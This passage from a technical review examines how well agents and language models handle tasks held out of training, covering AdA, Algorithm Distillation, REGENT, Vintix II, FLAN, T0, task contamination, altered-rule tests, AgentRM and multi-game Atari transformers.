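The main test used 1,000 tasks from the same generator, with new terrain and games that did not appear in training. Another test used hand-written tasks, 30 for one player and 28 for two. Bauer and colleagues divided AdA's reward on its last attempt by the best reward of a version fine-tuned on the test tasks. A score of 1 means AdA matched the fine-tuned version's best reward, which may be below the maximum possible.

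Extra attempts raised AdA's score on more than 80% of the 1,000 tasks, with an especially large gain on the second attempt. On the first attempt, AdA did as well as a network trained only on single attempts, so learning to adapt had not weakened its zero-shot performance. A separate version, trained partly on cooperative tasks, improved on almost 90% of a two-player test set.

For the comparison with people, 100 players completed 23 practice tasks before attempting the 30 single-player tasks. Median scores rose with more attempts for both AdA and the players, and AdA's rose at least as steeply on most tasks. The players reported lag, which makes the absolute scores harder to compare. People could solve Spacer Tool, in which the player has to push two objects together with a third, but AdA could not. AdA solved one version of a task that involved delicate handling of eight objects, while people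 failed it, probably because of the controls.

AdA and the human players improved at similar rates over the attempts in the test, but this comparison excludes their earlier experience. AdA acts 7.5 times a second, so 100 billion steps amount to about 420 years of play. The human players had 23 practice tasks in XLand and a lifetime of experience outside it.

### What improved adaptation

Bauer and colleagues varied one part of the system at a time and measured scores on held-out tasks:

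| What they varied | Versions compared | Effect on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the transformer | 6 million to 265 million weights | Larger networks scored higher, especially after several attempts |
| Length of memory | 600 to 4,200 timesteps | Longer memories helped, even when a shorter one could hold every attempt |
| Type of memory | Transformer or recurrent network | A plain recurrent network did much worse, but adding attention closed most of the gap |
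| Task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | The larger pool gave higher scores, with a bigger gain for the larger network |
| Choice of training tasks | Random or selected by difficulty | Both methods of selection did far better than random choice |
| Attempts per training task | Up to 6 or up to 24 | With up to 24, AdA kept improving beyond 13 attempts |

The results on size are more informative than Gato's, which mostly concerned trained tasks. Larger versions of AdA scored higher on held-out tasks, and the gain grew with the number of attempts, so size seems to have helped adaptation more than first-attempt performance. But larger networks also need more computation, and when every version had the same total amount, the best had a transformer of about 57 million weights. The largest network also did worse than a much smaller one when neither had a teacher at the start.

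As with the diversity threshold in regression, the number of tasks in the pool does not fully measure how varied the training was. The training system ran each task it accepted for 30 episodes of at least 75 timesteps, so the 25 billion steps in this comparison covered at most about 11 million tasks, a small part of even the smaller pool. The larger pool contained 12.5 times as many worlds and 10 times as many games, and this greater variety probably explains its advantage better than the 125-fold difference in combinations.

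A further comparison supports this. Enlarging the transformer beyond 42 million weights lowered its scores when every task took place in an empty room, but with varied terrain, scores kept rising up to at least 75 million. The two groups had different teachers, so the terrain may not account for the whole difference. Most of these comparisons also used one training run per version, though five repeated runs of one version gave similar scores.

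### New tasks from a familiar generator

Two XLand tasks can have different goals and rules, unlike two drone racetracks, so they count as separate tasks under the stricter definition. But the 1,000 test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, and even the hand-written ones used the same shapes, colours, relations, body and controls. AdA had to infer which rules applied in a world, but its training had already covered the kinds of rules that were possible.

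AdA's failures on the hand-written tasks suggest that this mattered. Using one object as a tool to move another is extremely rare in XLand's generated tasks, which may be why AdA failed at Spacer Tool. In another test, a person played the first attempt while AdA watched through the same first-person view. This helped AdA find a yellow cube that it usually missed, but it still could not solve Spacer Tool after seeing the solution, so finding the solution was not its only difficulty. Bauer and colleagues suggest that such tasks may be too unlike its training.

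AdA may have learned to adapt only within one distribution of tasks, as the regression transformers did. Tests on tasks designed independently of the generator, such as the interactive puzzle games in a later section, would give better evidence of a general ability. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) provides a greatly simplified version of XLand that lets other researchers study the method more cheaply. Its developers trained one baseline for a trillion steps, ten times as many as AdA's main single-player version.

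### Algorithm Distillation: copying the learning process

AdA needed a simulator to practise in billions of times. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that an agent could learn to adapt from recordings instead, as long as they showed other agents learning.

They first ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm from scratch on each training task and saved its whole history, from early attempts to expert play. They then trained a transformer by behaviour cloning, as Reed and colleagues had trained Gato, but gave it a history that spanned several episodes and included rewards. Because the recorded agent gets better over time, the transformer has to predict that improvement to predict the agent's next actions accurately. At test time, the history contains the transformer's own attempts, and it continues the pattern by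 improving on them.

The simplest navigation task, Dark Room, uses a 9 × 9 grid. The agent knows its own position but not which square is the goal, and has to find it using the rewards it receives. A harder version has an invisible key and door, giving 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of locations, of which fewer than 2,000 appeared in training. After practice within its context, the transformer performed almost optimally on mostly unseen combinations. It also learned to find a hidden platform in a 3D maze from images.

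Laskin and colleagues trained another transformer in the same way, but only on expert play. They call this baseline the most similar to Gato, although it also received rewards. It failed to explore and learn in most of the environments. The difference was clearest when they filled both transformers' histories with play from a partly trained agent. The transformer trained on expert play roughly maintained that level, while the one trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly optimal.

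The transformer also needed a long enough context. It improved only when the context held at least about one episode, and it learned near-optimally when the context held two to four. Gato's context would have been too short for this method even if its training data had shown learning.

The held-out tasks in these rooms differ only in the positions of the goal, key or door, so they are new instances under the stricter definition. The change was slightly larger in a test with ten slot-machine levers. The best rewards came from odd-numbered levers 95% of the time in training and from even-numbered levers 95% of the time in testing. The transformer learned nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied, and better than a network trained by meta-RL. It had therefore learned more than a preference for odd numbers, though the task was still to find a good lever among ten.

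### REGENT and the nearest-neighbour copier

In *REGENT*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024) asked how well an agent could perform in a new environment by looking up the relevant part of a demonstration at each step. Their simplest method, Retrieve and Play, finds the demonstrated situation closest to the current one and takes the action that the demonstrator took there. It uses no neural network to choose its actions and no training on other tasks.

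REGENT adds a transformer that receives the 19 closest situations with their actions and rewards. It combines the transformer's output with the copied action:

output = e^(−10d) × copied action + (1 − e^(−10d)) × transformer's output

where d is the distance to the closest situation, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a distance of 0, REGENT simply copies. At 0.1, the copied action has a weight of 37%, and at 0.5 it has less than 1%. The formula also works for button presses, where it averages probabilities over the possible buttons. The transformer therefore has most influence where the demonstrations give little guidance.

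Sridhar and colleagues trained REGENT on 145 environments from four families that Gato had also used: Atari, Meta-World, BabyAI and MuJoCo's simulated bodies. They held out five Meta-World tasks, five Atari games and two MuJoCo bodies. They mainly compared REGENT with JAT, the Gato-like model from *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*.

On the held-out Meta-World tasks and three of the Atari games, REGENT beat JAT, including versions that had trained on five to ten times as much data and versions fine-tuned on the new demonstrations. Retrieve and Play also beat the fine-tuned versions overall, though it had learned nothing from other environments. JAT did better when given the same retrieved situations as REGENT, but it still fell far short of REGENT's performance.

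REGENT consistently did better than Retrieve and Play with the same demonstrations, so training on 145 environments had taught its transformer to improve on copying. But the transformer still depended on copying in unseen environments, where REGENT performed like a random agent when the researchers removed the copied action from the formula.

The comparison with fine-tuning is less convincing. Full fine-tuning of JAT used only three passes through the new demonstrations, at a low learning rate. With 25 Meta-World demonstrations of 100 timesteps each, a pass covered 2,500 examples, whereas Reed and colleagues fine-tuned Gato for 10,000 steps. A method that changed fewer weights ran for 1,000 steps and did better on some Meta-World tasks, but still did worse than REGENT. Longer full fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap.

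Sridhar and colleagues also tested REGENT on unseen Procgen games, where it beat an earlier transformer that took whole demonstrations as its context. But it struggled with the two new MuJoCo bodies and with two held-out Atari games, Space Invaders and Star Gunner, whose episodes are about ten times as long as Pong's. All the held-out environments came from families REGENT had trained on.

### Vintix and Vintix II

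Later work has applied these methods to a wider range of tasks. The first Vintix model (2025) used Algorithm Distillation across several domains. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) report in *Vintix II* that this first model adapted well on training tasks but had limited success on unseen ones. Their new model has 928 million weights and was trained on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot hands, driving, and heating and cooling for buildings. They held out another 46 tasks from the same domains.

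Vintix II was trained on recordings of demonstrators whose actions the researchers had disturbed with varying amounts of noise, so the data included many poor situations. For each training example, the model receives a shuffled set of observations, actions and rewards from one task, along with a new observation. It has to predict what the undisturbed demonstrator would do next, rather than copy a whole learning history, so it can learn from bad play without imitating it.

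At test time, the model either receives 2,500 timesteps of expert demonstrations or starts with an empty context and learns from its own attempts. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the demonstrator, it scored as follows on held-out tasks when given demonstrations:

| Domain | Score with demonstrations |
|---|---|
| MetaDrive (driving) | 102 |
| ControlGym (control problems) | 100 |
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | 92 |
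| CityLearn (energy use in buildings) | 78 |

Starting with an empty context, the model did about as well as with demonstrations in eight of the ten domains. It did worse in Meta-World and in a set of tasks for two robot hands. Meta-World's held-out tasks are five new kinds of manipulation, while those in MuJoCo, one of the eight, are variations of training tasks with different parameters. The model may therefore need little help from demonstrations when a task differs from its training tasks only in a few numbers, and much more when the task is of a new kind.

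Some of the high scores may not reflect much adaptation. Polubarov and colleagues gave the model between 500 and 4,000 timesteps of demonstrations, and scores rose with more demonstrations in only three domains. In the other seven, the first 500 timesteps may have been enough, or the model may already have had a policy that suited the new tasks. A better test would be whether the model's score rises from one attempt to the next on each held-out task. The researchers plot scores across attempts by domain for the training tasks, and in four domains the model already scored close to the demonstrator on its first attempt.

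With demonstrations, Vintix II also scored 8.2% higher than REGENT on the five held-out Meta-World tasks, but the two tests differed. Polubarov and colleagues used better demonstrators, which lowers their model's score on this scale, and kept each goal in the same place between attempts. They argue that the fixed goals made their test harder, because the model saw far fewer goal positions in training. But fixed goals could also make the test easier if the demonstrations showed the exact position the arm had to reach. With only five tasks and these differences in method, the comparison does not establish which approach adapts better.

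Vintix II has separate input and output networks for each group of tasks with the same kinds of observation and action. A new driving task can use the networks trained for driving, but a domain with unfamiliar sensors or controls has no matching networks, so the model needs further training before it can attempt tasks there.

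## Language models: tasks held out of training and tasks met before unnoticed

Language models largely avoid Vintix II's difficulty with unfamiliar sensors and controls, because a written instruction can describe almost any task whose input and output are text. But testing them on unseen tasks is hard, because developers train them on a large part of the public web and nobody has a full list of the tasks it contains.

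Brown, Mann and colleagues (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) trained GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, to predict text. They described each test task in the prompt, usually with a few solved examples, and let GPT-3 continue the text. The weights stayed fixed, so any benefit from the examples came from in-context adaptation. On some tasks GPT-3 came close to the best fine-tuned models of the time. The researchers also reported that training on web text caused methodological problems with some test datasets.

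### Leaving out a whole type of task

In 2021 two teams tried to test language models on tasks that were clearly absent from part of their training. Both used instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a pretrained language model on many tasks phrased as instructions. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, built a model called FLAN from a network with 137 billion weights:

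1. They took 62 existing text datasets and sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis.
2. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turn an example into an instruction, such as a request to translate a given sentence into French.
3. They left out one cluster and fine-tuned the network on the others.
4. They tested the result, zero-shot, on the cluster they had left out.
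5. They repeated this with a fresh copy of the network for each cluster they wanted to test.

One of the clusters was natural language inference, in which the model reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first. For this test, Wei and colleagues removed every inference dataset from the instruction tuning, along with the paraphrase datasets, which are similar. Removing only one inference dataset would have been a weaker test, because the model would still have trained on the same task with the others.

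Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained a smaller model, T0, with 11 billion weights. They left four types of task out of training at once: inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and telling apart the senses of a word. They chose inference partly because most people can do it without training for it. They picked T0's final checkpoint by its scores on the training datasets, whereas Reed and colleagues had used attempts at the held-out task to find Gato's best checkpoint.

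FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. That count uses the best template for each dataset, which Wei and colleagues chose using labelled examples of the held-out task, so FLAN had slightly more help than "zero-shot" implies. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, although GPT-3 is about 16 times larger.

The T0 comparison may even overstate GPT-3's relative performance. Sanh and colleagues reported T0's median score over many wordings of each task, while GPT-3's published scores came from one wording per dataset. When they tried ten wordings on GPT-3 for one inference dataset, it scored 58.8% with the published wording and roughly 50%, the score expected from guessing, with the other nine.

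### What instruction tuning added

GPT-3 is a different network, so a comparison with FLAN's own untuned network is more informative. Wei and colleagues tested the untuned network both with no examples and with a few in its prompt. Every task in this table was absent from FLAN's instruction tuning:

| Held-out test | Untuned, no examples | Untuned, 5 or 10 examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
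| Translation, mean of six tests (BLEU score) | 10.0 | 31.7 | 31.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2, %) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Inference (ANLI R1, %) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| Choosing the end of a story (StoryCloze, %) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |

In translation and sentiment analysis, FLAN's instruction tuning raised S(0), the zero-shot score, to about the level the untuned network reached with five examples. The untuned network could evidently translate already and needed only some indication of what to do, so the ability that transferred was probably following instructions rather than translating.

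The results on inference and story endings are better evidence that training on other tasks improved performance on a new one, because instruction tuning helped a good deal, while examples in the prompt helped little or not at all. An exception is the inference dataset SNLI, on which FLAN scored 43.0% and the untuned network with examples scored 54.7%.

Instruction tuning also helped little on tasks that resemble ordinary text prediction. FLAN beat the untuned network on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun tasks phrased as sentences to complete. Wei and colleagues suggest that an instruction is largely redundant when the task has the same form as pretraining.

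Another of their experiments measured how the benefit of instruction tuning changes with more data from the new task. They used prompt tuning, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the network unchanged and trains only a short list of numbers placed before the input. With 32 training examples per task, the mean score over eight held-out tasks was 63.8 for the network without instruction tuning and 78.1 for FLAN. With the full training sets, the means were 79.2 and 87.4. The gain from instruction tuning fell from about 14 points to about 8, much as network B's gain in the first section shrank when the baseline had more data.

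### More types of task and larger networks

To test whether training on a wider range of tasks helped, Wei and colleagues held out three task clusters and trained on between one and seven of the others. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each cluster they added except sentiment analysis, and showed no sign of levelling off. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one improved the average by almost 10%. Using more templates per dataset made hardly any difference.

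The results for T0 were similar. Sanh and colleagues increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55, and the median score rose on all five held-out datasets in this comparison. Unlike Wei and colleagues, they also found that more wordings per dataset helped, perhaps because their 36 contributors wrote more varied ones.

The form of the training instructions also mattered. FLAN averaged 55.2 on four held-out clusters. A version trained on the same data, but with only the task and dataset name before each input, averaged 46.6 when given ordinary instructions. A version trained on bare inputs and outputs averaged 37.3. A name works much like the one-slot-per-task code in McLean and colleagues' robot-arm experiments, whereas a sentence describing a new task can reuse words from other instructions in the training data.

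The two teams got different results on how large a network must be for instruction tuning to transfer to held-out tasks, so there is probably no fixed threshold. Wei and colleagues tried networks with 422 million to 137 billion weights. Instruction tuning helped the two largest on held-out tasks but made those with 8 billion weights or fewer worse, which is negative transfer. They suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks may have used up the smaller networks' capacity. Sanh and colleagues saw improvements with only 3 billion weights. They point to their more varied wordings and to a different kind of pretraining, in which the network first learned to fill in missing pieces of text.

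### The text nobody checked for tasks

Wei and colleagues held clusters of tasks out of instruction tuning, but they did not remove whole types of task from the pretraining text. Pretraining used 2.49 trillion tokens, about 10,000 times as many as the roughly 246 million used in instruction tuning. A held-out cluster was therefore certain to be absent only from the last and smallest stage of training, and the model may have met similar tasks earlier. The same uncertainty affects robots that build on pretrained language models.

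Sanh and colleagues themselves raised the objection that a model may have already met a held-out task in its pretraining text. Many websites, for example, list trivia questions with their answers, which is exactly the data a developer would use to train a model to answer questions from memory. Sanh and colleagues suspect that such material explains much of what large language models can do zero-shot.

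Wei and colleagues checked whether FLAN's test examples overlapped with its pretraining text. They discarded every example that shared a run of roughly 13 words with that text, then compared FLAN's score on the remaining examples with its score on the full set. Some datasets overlapped almost completely, and only 14 of the 1,000 ANLI R1 examples remained. But most of the overlap in these datasets was in background passages, and across datasets they found that scores were not generally lower on the remaining examples.

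This check addresses only part of the objection. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) distinguishes test contamination, where the training text contains the test examples and their answers, from task contamination, where it contains other examples of the same task. A model might never have seen a particular inference question but have read thousands of similar ones with answers. Inference would then be a trained task, even if the overlapping examples were removed from the test.

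### Datasets released after the training text

A model cannot have trained on a dataset that did not exist when the model's developers collected its training text. Li and Flanigan used this to compare 12 models, including five versions of GPT-3, on 16 classification datasets. They counted how often a model beat the majority baseline, which gives the dataset's most common answer to every question. Models beat it significantly more often on datasets released before developers collected the training text than on datasets released afterwards.

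Contamination was least likely in 51 pairings of a model with a dataset, where the dataset came out after the model's training text and the model could not produce examples of the task when asked. Only one of the 51 showed a statistically significant improvement over the majority baseline, with or without examples in the prompt.

Li and Flanigan tested whether newer datasets are simply harder by comparing the scores of models fine-tuned on each dataset, and found no relation between those scores and the release date. A comparison of two GPT-3 versions gives similar evidence. From davinci-001 to davinci-002, average scores rose on datasets from before 2021 but fell on later ones, whereas a general improvement would be expected to raise both.

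The figure of one in 51 is less damning than it appears. Half of the 56 pairings of a model with a later dataset involve four models whose training text ended in 2020 or before, because more datasets postdate older models. These four were also among the weaker models. Li and Flanigan excluded five of the 56 pairings, all involving later versions of GPT-3, because the model could produce examples of the task. That is weak evidence that the model had seen examples, since a model that understands a task's description can make one up. Contamination is plausible for one of the two datasets in those five pairings, though, because its creators had tried it on GPT-3 before releasing it.

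The study is good evidence that familiar tasks inflated early zero-shot scores, but much weaker evidence that language models cannot do unfamiliar tasks, because it covers mostly weak models, all released by early 2023. For models of any strength, a dataset's recent release date guarantees only that its instances are new, because the dataset may ask for the same kind of judgement as one published ten years ago.

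### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Another approach is to change the rules of a task that models do well. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with 11 tasks. They asked models to add in number bases other than 10, to write programs in a version of Python that counts positions from 1 instead of 0, and to judge chess openings after the knights and bishops had swapped places. These tasks fit the kind of novelty listed in the first section where the rules are new but the goal is the same.

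Addition in base 9 shows how the method works. In base 10, 27 + 35 = 62. Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In the units column, 7 + 5 is one nine and three left over, which leaves 3 and carries 1, so the answer is 63. The procedure is otherwise the same as in base 10, so a model that has learned it in a general form should be able to apply it.

A low score could also mean that the model had misunderstood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a simpler question to each task, such as which number comes after a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually answered these questions well, so most of its failures on the main tasks did not come from missing the changed rule.

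GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 all did substantially worse overall on the altered tasks, whether or not the prompt asked them to reason step by step. In arithmetic, some scores dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though those are closest to base 10. Including up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed GPT-4's gap but didn't close it, and by then each further example added little.

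The models Wu and colleagues tested scored above chance on most of the altered tasks, and a model that was good at the ordinary version of a task was usually better at the altered version too. Memorised answers to ordinary sums would not help with base 9, so part of what the models had learned must have carried over. Wu and colleagues say that a model can reason and recite at once, in different proportions.

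This is a fair reply, but "above chance" needs a suitable baseline. A sum in which no column reaches nine has the same answer in base 9 as in base 10. About 24% of randomly chosen two-digit sums in base 9 are like this, so a model that ignored the changed rule could score about 24% on a test of such randomly chosen sums. Only a higher score would show transfer.

The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. An altered task may be harder for anyone, as when a musician has to recall a melody and then shift it to an unusual key. Wu and colleagues accept this, and add that people might also do worse under unfamiliar rules if they had little time. The drop could also understate the effect of unfamiliar rules, because the web contains some base-9 arithmetic and an entirely new rule might cause a larger drop.

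These were models from 2023. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar test on two small models, with about 3 and 7 billion weights, trained by reinforcement learning. Each test question contained a premise that contradicted what the models had learned, and the models had to reason from that premise. The larger model scored 74.8% on a comparison set and 41.2% on the contradictory questions, and the smaller one scored 64.2% and 36.0%. Both kept about 55% of their score, so in this pair the larger model was more accurate but no less dependent on familiar facts. Results from two small models are weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026. Puzzles written to be unlike existing material, such as those in ARC-AGI, test those systems more directly.

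### Language models trained to act

Developers also train language models as agents, which read a description of a situation, write a command and read the result. Results on held-out tasks can be much worse than FLAN's. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) used behaviour cloning to fine-tune a model with 8 billion weights on three tasks: shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), household chores in a text world (ALFWorld) and science experiments in another text world (SciWorld).

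In a preliminary test, three versions of a model were each trained on a single task. Training on WebShop raised the score there by 3.6 points but lowered the ALFWorld score by 34.3 and the SciWorld score by 44.4. All three versions improved on their own task and got worse on the other two, where scores fell by 33 points on average.

Xia and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the commands in the demonstrations more likely and all others less likely, including those a new task needs. Model size may matter too, since Wei and colleagues also saw instruction tuning harm FLAN's held-out performance at 8 billion weights. But a single task has far less variety than FLAN's mixture of tasks, and that might be the cause instead.

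Earlier agents trained on wider mixtures had a similar weakness. Xia and colleagues rebuilt one of them, Agent-FLAN (unrelated to FLAN), from the same 8-billion-weight model and reworded ALFWorld, one of its training tasks, without changing the meaning. Changing "with" to "using" in three commands cut Agent-FLAN's success rate from 67.2% to 21.6%. Its average over four such rewordings was 38.2%.

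They also retrained Agent-FLAN without any ALFWorld data, making ALFWorld a held-out task, and its success rate fell to 1.5%. On a more lenient measure, the proportion of the task completed, Agent-FLAN scored 79.7% with ALFWorld in its training and 19.7% without it, while the model that had received no agent training scored 51.1%. Training on other agent tasks therefore lowered the score on ALFWorld by about 31 points.

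### Training a judge instead

Xia and colleagues responded by leaving the agent's weights alone and training a second model to judge its progress:

1. They fine-tuned an agent on a quarter of the expert demonstrations for the three tasks, so that it was good enough to explore them.
2. This agent tried out many sequences of commands, which the system arranged as a branching tree.
3. The system gave each situation in the tree a value, based on how well the attempts passing through it turned out.
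4. A reward model learned to predict those values.
5. At test time, the original agent, without any fine-tuning, made five attempts at a task, and the reward model chose the best one.

The table gives scores out of 100. An asterisk marks a task from the training of Agent-FLAN or of the reward model.

| Task | Original agent | Agent-FLAN | Original agent with reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 57.8 | 61.3* | 62.4* |
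| ALFWorld | 51.1 | 79.7* | 67.7* |
| SciWorld | 48.5 | 10.9 | 50.1* |
| BabyAI | 52.1 | 35.3 | 70.6 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 22.5 | 10.1 | 30.0 |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | 37.7 | 25.5 | 33.3 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 44.0 | 80.0 |
| Tool queries | 76.1 | 45.7 | 82.1 |
| Tool operations | 41.6 | 26.8 | 43.9 |

Agent-FLAN did worse than the original agent on all seven tasks absent from its training. The reward model raised scores on five of its six unseen tasks, and the average gain across all six was nearly 10 points. Much of that average comes from the maze task. Every maze score is a multiple of four, so the test probably had only 25 mazes. Without the maze task, the average gain is 6 points. BabyAI, the task with the next largest gain, resembles ALFWorld and SciWorld.

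The original agent made one attempt at each task, while the version with a reward model made five. Extra attempts alone do not seem to explain the improvement. When an untrained language model chose among five attempts, the overall score was 52.1, slightly below the 52.7 for a single attempt. Making five attempts also requires an environment that can be reset between them, which is easy in a text game but often impossible when a command spends money or deletes a file.

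The agent gained no new ability from this method, because the reward model can only pick from what the agent already produces. Judging whether an attempt is going well seems to have transferred better than choosing the next command.

### Reinforcement learning against imitation

All these fine-tuned agents learned mainly by imitation. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning (RL) would have harmed them less and might have taught them something more general. For language models, imitation is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is behaviour cloning applied to text. In RL, the model learns from rewards for answers it writes itself.

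A small example shows why imitation and reinforcement learning might generalise differently. Suppose a model has three equally good ways to word a command and uses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If every demonstration uses the third, imitation pushes that wording towards 100% and the others towards zero. Reinforcement learning rewards all three equally, so on average it leaves their proportions unchanged. The model trained by imitation would then fail in an environment that accepts only the first wording, much as Agent-FLAN failed because of "using".

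*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) is the best-known case for reinforcement learning. It compares reinforcement learning with imitation on the GeneralPoints task and on visual navigation, then changes the rules or the appearance of the test. Models trained by reinforcement learning coped with both kinds of change, while those trained by imitation appeared to have memorised the training rules. But the reinforcement learning started from models that had already been through some imitation. They needed it to produce answers in a stable format, because a model that never writes a usable answer earns no reward to learn from.

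Other work extends the claim to more distant tasks. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) summarises earlier findings that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved models on other subjects, including some that involve little reasoning, while imitation on mathematics often made models worse on those low-reasoning subjects. Imitation also caused more forgetting. One explanation is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, which keeps it closer to its starting point, as in the example of the three wordings.

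The same paper disputes the conclusion that reinforcement learning generalises better, reporting that ordinary imitation can match or beat it on new variations when the training data are suitable. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that there is a gap in models that handle images and text, but proposes filtering the training examples to narrow it. It also notes that relatively small models have sometimes reasoned better after imitating a stronger model than after reinforcement learning.

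The disagreement is partly about what the usual comparison measures. Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in both its objective and its data. It trains on many different attempts by the model itself, which vary much more than demonstrations from a single expert in a single format. If better demonstrations remove most of the gap, then much of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from its data. Laskin and colleagues' Algorithm Distillation supports this view outside language. Their transformer learned to adapt to new tasks by imitation alone when it was trained on recordings of other agents learning.

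The evidence favours reinforcement learning over imitating a narrow set of demonstrations, at least for preserving what a model can already do. It does not establish that reinforcement learning teaches models to handle new tasks in general. The two models in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* were trained with reinforcement learning, yet their scores still fell by about 30 points when a premise contradicted what they had learned.

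*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) separates two questions: whether training an agent on some tasks in an environment helps with other tasks there, and whether it helps in an unseen environment with different background knowledge, observations and commands. Within the same environment, it reports significant generalisation to tasks of other difficulty levels, and a further benefit from training on easy tasks before hard ones. This is encouraging for developers who can train in the environment where the agent will work. Agent-FLAN's failures on unseen tasks were in unseen environments, where the commands themselves change.

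## Video-game agents on games they were not trained on

A new video game usually looks different from earlier ones and changes what the buttons and objects do. A button that made the character jump in one game may reload a gun in the next, and an object that earned points may now take away a life. In the terms of the first section, a new game brings new rules and usually a new goal, while a new level of a familiar game is only a new instance.

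Atari games share an emulator and a set of actions, as *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes, so an agent keeps the same controls when it moves from one to another. Modern commercial games may share only the keyboard and mouse.

### Five held-out Atari games

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022), Lee, Nachum and colleagues at Google trained one transformer with 200 million weights on 41 Atari games and held out five others: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. The training data consisted of 4.1 billion steps of play, from beginner to expert, recorded as an older type of agent, DQN, learned each game separately.

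Reed and colleagues had left out the weaker episodes when they trained Gato. Lee and colleagues kept them, so they needed a way to make the transformer play like the better ones. In their training sequences, each action follows a return, which is the total reward still to come. The transformer therefore learns which actions tend to go with high returns and which with low ones. During play, the system chooses each action in three steps:

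1. The transformer gives a probability for each possible return R from −20 to 100.
2. The system adds 10 × (R + 20) / 120 to the logarithm of each probability, which favours high returns.
3. The system samples a return from the adjusted probabilities, then samples an action that fits it.

Suppose the transformer assigns a return of 10 five times the probability of a return of 34. The adjustment multiplies the odds in favour of 34 by e², or about 7.4, which makes 34 roughly 1.5 times as likely as 10. A return with almost no probability to begin with stays unlikely, so the system targets high scores that are still within reach.

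The transformer outperformed the recordings it learned from, but only on games it had trained on. It averaged 126% of the human score on those 41 games, compared with 101% for the recordings. Both averages cover only the middle half of the games, which limits the effect of extreme scores. Specialist models, each trained on one game, did better than the transformer.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of their pretrained transformer on each game held out of training, using 1% of that game's recordings. This was roughly 500,000 steps, or about nine hours of play, much of it poor. The pretrained transformer did better on these games than every other method they tried. Larger versions also did better after fine-tuning, which is evidence that size can help with new games as well as games the model was trained on.

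The gain over training from scratch is harder to establish because the from-scratch baseline was a different kind of network trained with a different method, a reinforcement-learning algorithm called CQL. Networks trained with CQL had also done badly on the 41 training games, so the baseline was easy to beat. Subtracting its score therefore does not give the transfer gain G(k).

In a fairer comparison with CQL on both sides, a network pretrained on the 41 games did better on the new games than one trained from scratch on the same 1% of data. Pretraining on some Atari games therefore seems to help with others, but the experiment does not show how much of the transformer's lead came from this transfer.

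### Why Boxing came out differently

Boxing was the only Atari game in Gato's held-out test, and pretraining appeared to make Gato worse at it. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| | Gato | Multi-Game Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out Atari games | 1 | 5 |
| Atari recordings used in pretraining | Stronger episodes only | All stages of learning |
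| What the network learned to predict on Atari | Actions | Returns, actions and rewards |
| Data from the new game | 1 to 1,000 expert demonstrations | About 500,000 steps of mixed quality |
| From-scratch baseline | The same transformer | CQL with a different network |

The amount of data from the new game is an unlikely explanation. A Boxing match lasts up to two minutes, so 1,000 demonstrations could contain up to 33 hours of play, more than three times what Lee and colleagues used for each game. Gato's pretraining also gave no advantage when there were few demonstrations.

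The training method may have mattered. Lee and colleagues also pretrained networks only to represent what was happening in the games, then fine-tuned them by behaviour cloning. These networks beat the from-scratch baseline but fell short of the transformer, so learning to interpret the screen probably accounts for only part of the benefit. But they did not test an ordinary behaviour-cloning transformer on the held-out games, so it is unclear whether predicting returns made the difference.

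The choice of games may matter even more. Each of the five held-out games is fairly similar to at least one of the 41 training games. Pong, like Breakout, involves hitting a ball with a paddle. Space Invaders resembles Demon Attack, Star Gunner resembles Chopper Command, and the other two take place in mazes, as do Bank Heist and Amidar. Boxing, a fist fight seen from above, has no obvious counterpart, but Lee and colleagues used it for training, so their results cannot show whether their method would have transferred to it.

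The most likely reasons for the different results seem to be Gato's stricter baseline and its more unusual held-out game. The transformer in the Google study had to learn new rules for its five games, and it had hours of recorded play to learn them from. But it could already have learned from other games how to track a ball, dodge shots and find its way through a maze.

### Apple's agent and its familiar games

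To build Apple's Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA), Szot and colleagues started with a model with 7 billion weights that already handled images and text. They fine-tuned it on 2.2 million recordings of successful attempts at games, robot control, navigation and phone use. They then used reinforcement learning on three groups of tasks, one of which was the 16 Procgen games.

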